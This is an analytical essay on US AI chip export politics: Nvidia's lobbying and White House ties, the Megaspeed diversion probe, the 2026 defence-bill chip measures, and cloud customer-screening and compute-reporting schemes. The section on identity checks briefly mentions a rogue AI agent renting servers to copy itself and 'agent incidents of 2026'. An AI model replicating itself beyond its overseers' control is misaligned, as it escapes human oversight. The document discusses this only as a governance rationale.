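Technology companies and investors put much more into the midterm elections than into lobbying, but chip exports were a minor theme.

| Backers | Amount | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz (a venture capital firm), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, through Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national AI law in place of state laws |
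| Meta, through its own political committees | about $65 million, as reported in February 2026 | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic, through Public First Action | $40 million in 2026 | AI safeguards, including chip export controls |

The amounts are not strictly comparable, because one was raised, one was planned and one was donated. But investors, Meta and Brockman clearly had more to spend than Anthropic's side.

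The early results were mixed. In Illinois's Democratic primaries in March, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. A group linked to Public First Action backed Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary challenge. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because political groups like to support candidates who would probably win anyway, and voters in these districts were also weighing many other issues.

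Nvidia came late to this kind of spending. It formed a political action committee in 2026, telling employees that decisions in Congress could have substantial consequences for the AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. Such a committee collects voluntary donations from employees and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so it can help Nvidia get to know politicians but can't match the spending of Leading the Future.

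### Influence that lobbying figures miss

Nvidia's access to the president gives it more influence than its lobbying budget does. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes frequent White House visits and flattery as part of how technology companies now win favours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a company conference in Washington in 2025 that he had come "to be in service of the president", according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence.

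The events of November 2026 show how close Nvidia and the Trump administration had become. Jensen Huang resigned mid-month, and finance chief Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Trump then publicly called for Huang's return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him hours later, on November 23, after an assessment involving senior government officials. The Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* listed him as president and chief executive for its December 3 hearing.

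At that hearing, Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to let the board speak to administration officials about Huang's return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Few companies get this kind of help, but it also gives the government power over Nvidia, because a chief executive who owes his return partly to the president will find it harder to oppose him.

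Nvidia also knows more about its chips than the officials who regulate them. Export rules have to set numerical limits, and Nvidia can design chips that stay within them. The main measure since 2022 has been a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of 2,368 (296 × 8), well below the 4,800 at which the strictest controls began. But it gave the H20 faster memory than the much more powerful H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was good for serving users even though it was poor for training.

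This advantage extends to information about smuggling. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In December 2026 he told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He may have learned more in the meantime, but for those 19 months Nvidia was both profiting from the sales and one of the main sources of information about where the chips went.

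The government also benefits when Nvidia does well. In the quarter to October, Nvidia's net income was $12.2 billion below its operating income, probably all because of tax, though some of that tax goes to other countries. A fall in Nvidia's share price would also hurt millions of Americans' retirement savings. Still, these interests do not depend much on China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue. Even if the government took a quarter of that, it would get $600 million, about a twentieth of the $12.2 billion.

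### The end of the AI diffusion rule

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries could buy them up to a limit, and China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Nvidia campaigned against the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies would have had to comply.

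Nvidia's arguments may have helped, but its money can hardly have been decisive, since the company had barely begun to lobby. The new administration was already undoing many of its predecessor's policies. Trump was also in the Gulf that week announcing large AI deals, and limits on chip sales would have complicated them. Microsoft and Oracle had also objected to the rule because it restricted where they could build data centres.

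A month earlier, the same administration had begun requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion as a result. The president's goodwill did not yet protect the company when he wanted to pressure Beijing.

### Paying the government for permission

Nvidia then wanted the Trump administration to drop the licence requirement it had imposed on H20 chip exports. In July 2025, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant licences. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, describes this as a reversal of Biden-era restrictions, although the requirement was Trump's own. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200's performance score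 under the export rules is 6.7 times the H20's.

These are probably the clearest cases in which Huang's access helped Nvidia, but the administration also had its own reasons. It was negotiating with China over rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 to those talks. Several of Trump's advisers also believed that selling older American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on them. Nvidia had been making this argument for months, so it's hard to tell whether the company persuaded the advisers or they already believed it.

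The revenue share is unusual because exporters normally pay only small licence fees, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, the government found a way around this ban for the H200. The chips come from Taiwan, so they would be subject to a 25% import tariff when they passed through the United States for testing on their way to China.

A 25% share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China discourages those exports when chips are scarce but does little to limit them when chips are plentiful. If a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100, which roughly matches Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the share cuts Nvidia's profit on it from $75 to $50. That is still a very good profit if the chip would otherwise go unsold. But in a shortage Nvidia could sell the same chip in America and keep the whole $75, so a Chinese buyer would have to pay about $133 to match it.

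Taking a 25% share of H200 sales gives the government a financial interest in approving them, since licensing $10 billion of the chips would bring in $2.5 billion. A general levy on chips would avoid this conflict of interest because the government would collect the same rate wherever the chips went.

The deals have brought the US government little money. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter after the August agreement, so the government's 15% share would be $7.5 million. Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approving huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Nonetheless, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors to expect no revenue from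 China. Even with Washington's permission to sell, Nvidia couldn't get Beijing to allow the purchases.

### Why Amazon and Microsoft opposed Nvidia

Nvidia's most impressive victory in Congress was over the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia wanted it removed, arguing that American customers were not short of chips and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Congress left it out of the final defence bill.

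Republican senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, told Huang in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. That matches Nvidia's total lobbying spending for 2025, so Banks seems to be attributing all of it to one bill. The White House also opposed the act, and congressional leaders often drop disputed measures from the defence bill because they need the bill to pass. Nvidia would have had a much harder time fighting the act if the president had supported it.

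The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft supported the act publicly and that Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff privately that it did too. Both had good commercial reasons, because the act would have put them first in the queue for chips. If Nvidia can make 100 chips, American companies want 100, and Chinese companies want another 20, free competition will either raise the price or leave some American orders unfilled. Nvidia gains from having more bidders, while the hyperscalers pay more or wait longer.

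The hyperscalers would have benefited in other ways. The bill would have exempted trusted American companies from some export licences, making it easier for the hyperscalers to equip their data centres abroad. Restricting chip sales to China also holds back Alibaba and other Chinese cloud companies that compete with them. And Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, so they have less reason than most Nvidia customers to protect its business.

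Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is consistently for or against export controls. Microsoft joined Nvidia in opposing the diffusion rule, which would have limited Microsoft's foreign data centres, but then disagreed with Nvidia by supporting a bill that would have helped Microsoft get chips. Amazon supported the bill privately, perhaps because it depends so much on Nvidia as a supplier.

Upstream firms also disagree at other points in the supply chain. AMD sells chips similar to Nvidia's and has lobbied alongside it. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has more to lose from controls on equipment than on finished chips. American equipment makers already face strict limits and have reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors.

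Upstream companies don't all use their profits to push policy in the same direction. Amazon and Microsoft together spent more than five times as much on lobbying as Nvidia in 2025, though only a small part of that can have gone toward chip exports. A rule that hurts chipmakers but helps their largest customers has a better chance of passing than one that hurts both.

### What Megaspeed shows about supplier checks

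Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials are investigating whether any of them reached China illegally. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The investigation does not prove wrongdoing by Megaspeed or Nvidia.

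Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). That would be nearly 20,000 chips, assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server.

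The chips could have come from server makers or resellers that bought them from Nvidia, or they could have been in transit when the ban began. Either would mean that a chipmaker can't cut off a buyer just by refusing its orders. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers, so it would also have to make its customers check their own customers.

Touchberry (2026) reports in *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* that Huang blames bad actors in a complicated supply chain, and that senators of both parties were unconvinced. This customer's money seems unlikely to have motivated carelessness, because $787 million is less than 1% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. But thorough checks would cost money and slow down sales to every customer, while most of the harm from a diverted chip falls on others. Nvidia's position resembles that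 of Shavell's judgment-proof firms, except that Nvidia could easily pay a fine. Stricter enforcement should therefore work better on Nvidia than on a small reseller that can go bankrupt and start again under another name.

The government's own handling of chip exports is also in dispute. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how the Commerce Department handled restrictions on Megaspeed, and *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the administration is divided over the case. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that lawmakers had already asked in November for oversight of the department's export policy.

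Malaysia and Singapore have also stepped up their inquiries into chip diversion, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all of its restricted chips. Such an audit can confirm where chips are, but not who uses them over the internet. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts that remote use at some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

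### The defence bill of December 2026

On December 3, the day of Huang's Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed. Congress and the president still have to approve the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
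|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote use by Chinese companies; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, after giving allies 150 days to match US controls |

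Nvidia wanted these provisions removed or weakened. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies were still lobbying the administration to do this in September. But at the hearing, Banks told Huang that he now claimed to support legislation his company had fought. Huang said he did not recall Banks's earlier comments about this.

The bills were well advanced before the Megaspeed scandal, although Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the scandal to Nvidia's defeat. Banks had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defence bill by July 15, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Two days later, Chow (2026) reported the plan to include all three measures in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.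 Congress's distrust of China and its anger over the H200 decision probably explain why the bills got that far.

The scandal may still have decided the outcome. The GAIN AI Act had also been in the Senate's version of the defence bill, but Nvidia defeated it in the final negotiations. In 2026 the allegations emerged just before that stage. On November 10, Reuters described the three measures only as candidates for inclusion (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Scott did not signal his support until December 3 (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His opening statement warned against putting profit before national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

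Nvidia also had less to lose than in 2025. It had already told investors to expect nothing from China, so a ban would not lower its forecasts. ASML had more at stake, and it got a concession. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission. This suggests that companies can still soften the details of a bill after losing the main argument.

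### How good are Nvidia's arguments?

Nvidia's influence would be less worrying if the company were right about export controls. Its best argument is that a ban gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected market. Huang has estimated that China could spend $50 billion a year on AI chips. If Huawei won all of that and spent 20% of it on developing better chips, that would be $10 billion a year, more than a quarter of Nvidia's operating expenses. Chinese programmers would learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. In time Huawei could sell to the rest of the world, and American export controls would lose their effect because buyers would have an alternative.

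One argument for selling China chips that are a generation old is that Chinese labs would stay behind and remain dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

Whether this works depends on how many Huawei chips each Nvidia chip replaces. Suppose Nvidia sells China a million H200s, and Huawei loses sales equal to 100,000 of them. Chinese labs gain the equivalent of 900,000 H200s, and Huawei loses little business. If Huawei instead loses sales equal to 900,000, Chinese labs gain only 100,000, and Nvidia has taken most of Huawei's market.

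The first case is closer to the truth as long as Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its manufacturers lack the most advanced equipment, so Chinese companies would probably buy every chip it made as well as Nvidia's. The MATCH Act is meant to prolong this shortage. Nvidia's argument gets stronger if Huawei's production catches up.

Beijing's behaviour also weakens the argument. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 even when Washington allowed them, because they want a domestic industry whatever the United States does. Keeping China dependent on American chips works only if the Chinese government accepts that dependence. Nvidia has also not needed the Chinese market to pay for its research so far, since its revenue doubled in a year with only about 2% coming from China.

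Nvidia has also argued against chip controls on security grounds, warning in 2025 that building "kill switches" or backdoors into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way to disable hospitals, banks and other essential systems. This is a serious objection to any design that lets someone turn off a chip remotely. A single stolen key could put millions of machines at risk, and foreign customers might switch to a supplier their own government trusted more.

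That objection is much weaker against location checks, which don't need the power to switch anything off. A trusted server can send a chip a random number and time how long the chip takes to return it with a digital signature. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. However, someone who stole the chip's signing key could fake the answer.

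Nvidia has since accepted part of this idea. On November 30 it said it would require GPU clouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement came three days before Huang's hearing, so it may have been an attempt to prevent stricter laws. Even so, Nvidia will now find it harder to claim that tracking is impractical. Tracking could also help with safety directly, since countries that agreed to slow AI development would need to verify how many chips each was using.

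The 18-month ban is too short to settle the argument about Huawei, because designing a new chip and building the factories to make it usually takes longer. Huawei could look weak when the ban expires even if Nvidia is right about the next ten years. A better early sign would be whether Huawei has chips left over after supplying Chinese customers. If it starts exporting large numbers of them, Congress will have a stronger reason to listen to Nvidia.

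## Will cloud providers check their customers and report large training runs?

Location tracking can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but a Chinese lab can still rent that chip over the internet. Cloud providers know more about these rentals than chipmakers do, so several proposals would have them verify their customers' identities and tell the government about very large training runs. Providers will probably check customers when they could lose their chip supply or government contracts over a violation. They have much less reason to report a large American customer's training runs, and even less to report their own.

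### What a provider can see

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to verify who its customers are and to refuse or report some of them. Banks have followed such rules for decades. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending them to companies that rent out enough compute to train a frontier model. A provider would record the customer's directors and anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, check those names against government lists, and ask in general terms what the compute was for.

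Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold for checks at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, so that only a handful of customers would face them. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay. The provider would also confirm that the customer is a real legal entity, partly to stop a rogue AI agent from renting machines to copy itself. That risk probably seemed more far-fetched in 2023 than it does since the agent incidents of 2026.

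*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) identifies what providers could learn without reading their customers' files. Much of this information is already in billing and maintenance records.

| Information | Can the provider see it? | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Use a false identity or a shell company |
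| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, from billing | Split the order between providers |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Alter the workload, probably losing some performance |
| How busy each chip is | At some providers | Alter the workload in the same way |
| Code, training data, model design | No, unless the customer shares them | – |

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented gives an upper limit on the operations a customer could have run, but it doesn't show what the customer used them for. Suppose the government wants reports of any training run above 10^26 operations, and a customer has used 1.2 × 10^26. The customer may have trained one model above the threshold, or it may have used a third of its operations to train a model and the rest on experiments. The second split would be normal, since Egan and Heim put a developer's total use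 at two to four times that of the final run.

A customer trying to avoid being reported could split a training run that uses 120% of the threshold equally among three providers. Each provider would see only 40% of the threshold, below the 50% at which Egan and Heim suggest a first warning. Providers could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Heim and colleagues suggest also monitoring how fast customers use compute, because a customer that trains one model in stages at different providers still needs a very large cluster at each stage.

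Usage patterns can help cloud providers tell training from other work. A big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and the chips exchange data with each other at regular intervals but send little to the internet. In one test cited by Heim and colleagues, a classifier trained on this kind of technical data was 95% accurate across ten types of AI model.

If few workloads are training runs that a provider should report, a classifier with a 5% error rate can flag mostly the wrong ones. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large workloads a year, and 20 of them are training runs that it should report. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 workloads that don't need reporting. Sending all of these to the government would annoy hundreds of customers.

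More recent methods do better and need less cooperation from the provider. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

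In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated something similar for an entire data centre. When many chips train a model together, power use rises and falls with each training step, and their method tracks this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm, only varying the amount of work per step wildly worked. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the example above, this would mean catching about 17 of 20 disguised runs with 10 false alarms. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

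These methods can reveal that someone is training a large model, and roughly how large, but not whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer ran the right safety tests. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses secure areas built into chips, will eventually let a customer prove such things without revealing its code. As developers learn to do more with less compute, a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch, so Egan and Heim want the government to revise it regularly.

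### What happened to the earlier US rules

President Trump first ordered customer checks on January 19, 2021. His order was about foreign hackers who rented American servers, not AI. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a reporting requirement for large training runs, and the Commerce Department then proposed two rules.

| Measure | What it asked for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 order | US cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities | Still in force, but it needs a rule to take effect |
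| October 2023 order | Developers report training runs above 10^26 operations; owners report very large clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers' large runs | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| January 2024 proposal | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify every foreign customer, and report large training runs by foreigners | Not final when Biden left office; apparently stalled since |
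| September 2024 proposal | US developers and cluster owners send the government quarterly reports | Not final when Trump revoked the order behind it |

Trump's administration could have finished the rule proposed in January 2024 without adopting any of Biden's AI policy, because its identity checks rest on an order that Trump himself issued in 2021 and left in place. The September 2024 proposal mattered more for safety because it covered American labs. Without it, developers decide for themselves what to tell the government about their training runs, and their cloud providers have no federal duty to report those runs.

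In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have filled part of this gap by making operators of large clusters check customers who bought enough compute to train one of the most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Export controls then became the main way to get cloud providers to check their customers. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences, offered faster access to chips for foreign data centres it had approved in advance. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* says the aim is quick and reliable exports to trusted users. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an operator might have to provide detailed information about its customers to qualify. This gives providers a reason to screen customers even if they don't expect to be fined for failing to do so.

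In January 2026, BIS also began requiring customer checks and safeguards on remote access before it would consider exports of H200-class chips to China (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a company could often rent chips to Chinese customers it couldn't legally sell them to. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence, but Chinese customers could still rent chips from an operator without a Chinese parent.

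BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, in any location, that gives a Chinese company access to a significant amount of compute. The same applies if the data centre's customer is based in Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or if the customer's ultimate parent is based in any of these places.

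"Significant" means a total performance score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which is about 760 H200s, or fewer of the newer chips. At 34% of their peak speed, a utilisation Heim and colleagues use, 760 H200s would need more than 12 years to do 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore much stricter than the one in Biden's order, though it applies to far fewer customers.

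| Who | Main duties under the rule |
|---|---|
| Chip exporters and resellers | Check who owns and controls their customers; get a licence if they know the chips will serve a covered company above the threshold |
| Data centre operators abroad | Check who owns and controls their customers; get a licence before a change of use takes a covered company above the threshold |
| Operators already serving covered companies above the threshold | Get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027 |
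| Anyone exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Get a licence whatever the use, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the exporter files reports |

According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres have to identify their end users. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. It is less clear how the limit applies to several Chinese customers at one site. If each had its own allowance, ten unrelated companies could together rent ten times the limit.

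Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely and choosing not to check. The general civil penalty for breaking that law can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BIS can also cut a company off from American technology. It warns that operators who miss the 90-day deadline could face export restrictions, and it threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

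The rule has large gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A provider that can't read its customer's code will struggle to confirm that a Chinese social media company is training a recommender and not a chatbot, because both can be trained on the same chips. The rule is also about exports, so it seems to leave out a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The January 2024 proposal would at least have made the provider record who that customer was.

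Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. They argue that a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas the United States can't take back a chip once it is in China. A ban might also push Chinese companies to build their own supply. The November rule is partly consistent with this argument, because BIS will review licence applications case by case. The rule could still amount to a ban if BIS grants few licences.

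### What the companies asked for

Microsoft was an early supporter of customer checks. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, called for know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for AI infrastructure, and for licensing the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Egan and Heim saw this as goodwill that the government could use. They also warned that providers know much more than regulators do, so the government would need outside experts to avoid writing rules that suited the industry. Amazon and Google made broader promises about safety and security to the White House that year, but these didn't include checking cloud customers.

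Someone can support checking a few frontier developers without supporting checks on every customer. The January 2024 proposal covered all foreign customers, even someone renting one small server. A committee of telecoms and technology executives that advises the president had criticised this idea in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee argued that such checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American clouds less competitive. The first objection seems strong, since a hacker can sign up with a stolen identity, but it is weaker against a check on someone who wants to rent 30,000 chips for three months.

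Chipmakers made a similar complaint about the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries. Their American trade group, SIA (2025), called it "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how many they had. These objections are partly self-interested, but a rule that covers fewer customers is also easier to enforce.

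The government issued the November rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Those details determine how much business a provider loses, so lobbying will probably be heaviest on them.

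### When does screening pay?

Suppose a share *q* of a provider's customers are forbidden, and the provider earns a margin *m* on each of them. If it doesn't screen, it has a probability *p* of getting caught serving one, and then pays a penalty *F*. A forbidden customer is therefore worth *m* − *pF* on average. Screening removes these customers at a cost of *c* for every customer, forbidden or not. It pays when

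q(pF − m) > c.

If *pF* is smaller than *m*, the left side is negative, and screening is unprofitable even if it is free. The following example compares two invented providers and counts only customers large enough to matter under the November rule.

| | Hyperscaler | GPU cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers that are forbidden (*q*) | 1% | 5% |
| Yearly margin on each (*m*) | $20 million | $20 million |
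| Chance of getting caught (*p*) | 30% | 15% |
| Fine (*F*) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Screening cost per customer (*c*) | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Yearly gain from screening, per customer | $50,000 | −$400,000 |

The GPU cloud has five times the share of customers it is forbidden to serve, but it makes more money by not screening customers. Even if the government paid the full cost of screening, the company would still lose $250,000 per customer by doing it. Doubling the chance of getting caught from 15% to 30% would turn that loss into a gain of $350,000, so enforcement matters more here than reducing the cost of screening.

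A fine of twice the transaction's value deters high-margin firms less. If a provider keeps a fraction μ of the price as margin, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of getting caught, *p*, is above μ/2. That threshold is about 20% for AWS, which has an operating margin of 39%, and 10% for a provider with a margin of 20%. This is one way high upstream profits make rules harder to enforce, at least if fines are the only penalty.

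The margin *m* also depends on whether chips are scarce. If a provider has a waiting list, it can refuse a forbidden customer and rent the same chips to someone else, so *m* is close to zero. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, *m* is most of the price, because the provider has already paid for the building and the hardware. Providers will therefore find it easiest to obey the November rule during a shortage like the one in 2026. If demand falls, an indebted GPU cloud with idle chips would have more reason to break the rule.

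Screening also makes mistakes. Suppose the hyperscaler's checks catch only 80% of forbidden customers and wrongly turn away 1% of legitimate ones, each worth the same $20 million. The wrongful rejections cost $198,000 per customer screened, almost four times as much as the screening. Together with the missed forbidden customers, they turn the gain of $50,000 into a loss of $168,000. A provider in this position would run a quick check that rarely rejects anyone.

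### Reputation, contracts and smaller rivals

A hyperscaler could lose more than the fines. AWS has been earning operating profit at a rate of about $71 billion a year. If a scandal cost a company of that size 1% of a year's profit, through lost government contracts or worried customers, that would add $710 million to the penalty. Even counting its mistakes, screening would then be worth about $1.5 million per customer to the hyperscaler.

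The GPU cloud may have no government contracts, but it can't survive without new chips. If getting caught would destroy a business worth $2 billion, screening gains the firm almost $14 million per customer. The threat of export restrictions should therefore work much better on it than a fine. Because of Shavell's judgment-proof problem, the threat would not work on a reseller worth only $50 million. Its owners make $20 million from one forbidden customer, while a 15% chance of losing the whole firm costs them $7.5 million on average.

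BIS would find it harder to threaten a hyperscaler with the loss of advanced chips. Cutting Amazon off would disrupt thousands of American businesses, so Amazon could reasonably doubt that the government would do it.

The chance of getting caught also depends on politics. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although BIS has to enforce it. ABC News reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. If operators expect the government to enforce the rule only when relations with China are bad, they will estimate a lower *p* than they would from the number of inspectors alone.

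Hyperscalers may even gain from strict rules. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year would take about 0.005% of AWS's revenue at its latest rate, but 5% of revenue at a GPU cloud with $200 million in sales. The November rule gives American companies another advantage, because they can equip data centres in Malaysia or Brazil without the country licence that local competitors need. Microsoft's call for licensed data centres may have been sincere, but licences would also have kept out some of its smaller rivals.

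Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their scheme would cover only providers that can host very large AI workloads. That seems right for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but more doubtful for one that a provider can reach with 760 chips.

### Are banks a good comparison?

US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce the rule for more than a decade and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. During that time, *p* was close to zero. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Bank customers adapted by splitting their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, and cloud customers could similarly split training runs to stay below a reporting threshold.

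The cost of the banking rules is a weaker reason for worry. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. FinCEN, the main US enforcement agency, had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024, so companies bear almost all the expense. But banks have to monitor millions of customers. If a frontier compute scheme covered 200 customers nationwide, and each check cost $1 million, the total would be $200 million, about 0.5% of what the financial industry spends.

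Banks also report too much. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. It has roughly 350 staff, so that is more than 50 reports per person every working day, though other agencies read them too. To see why banks over-report, suppose a report costs a bank $1,000, and failing to report a criminal carries a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. The bank then saves money on average by filing a report whenever it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the customer is a criminal.

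A cloud provider is more likely to report too little, because its customers are large. Suppose reporting a lab to the government would cost the provider $5 million on average, since the lab might move to a competitor. If staying silent about a real problem carried a 30% chance of a $100 million fine, the provider would have a financial reason to report only when it was at least 17% sure that something was wrong. US law stops a bank from telling a customer about a suspicious activity report, so the bank rarely loses business over one. A compute reporting scheme could include the same secrecy rule. If providers routinely reported every run above a threshold, a lab would also have less reason to blame its own provider for reporting it.

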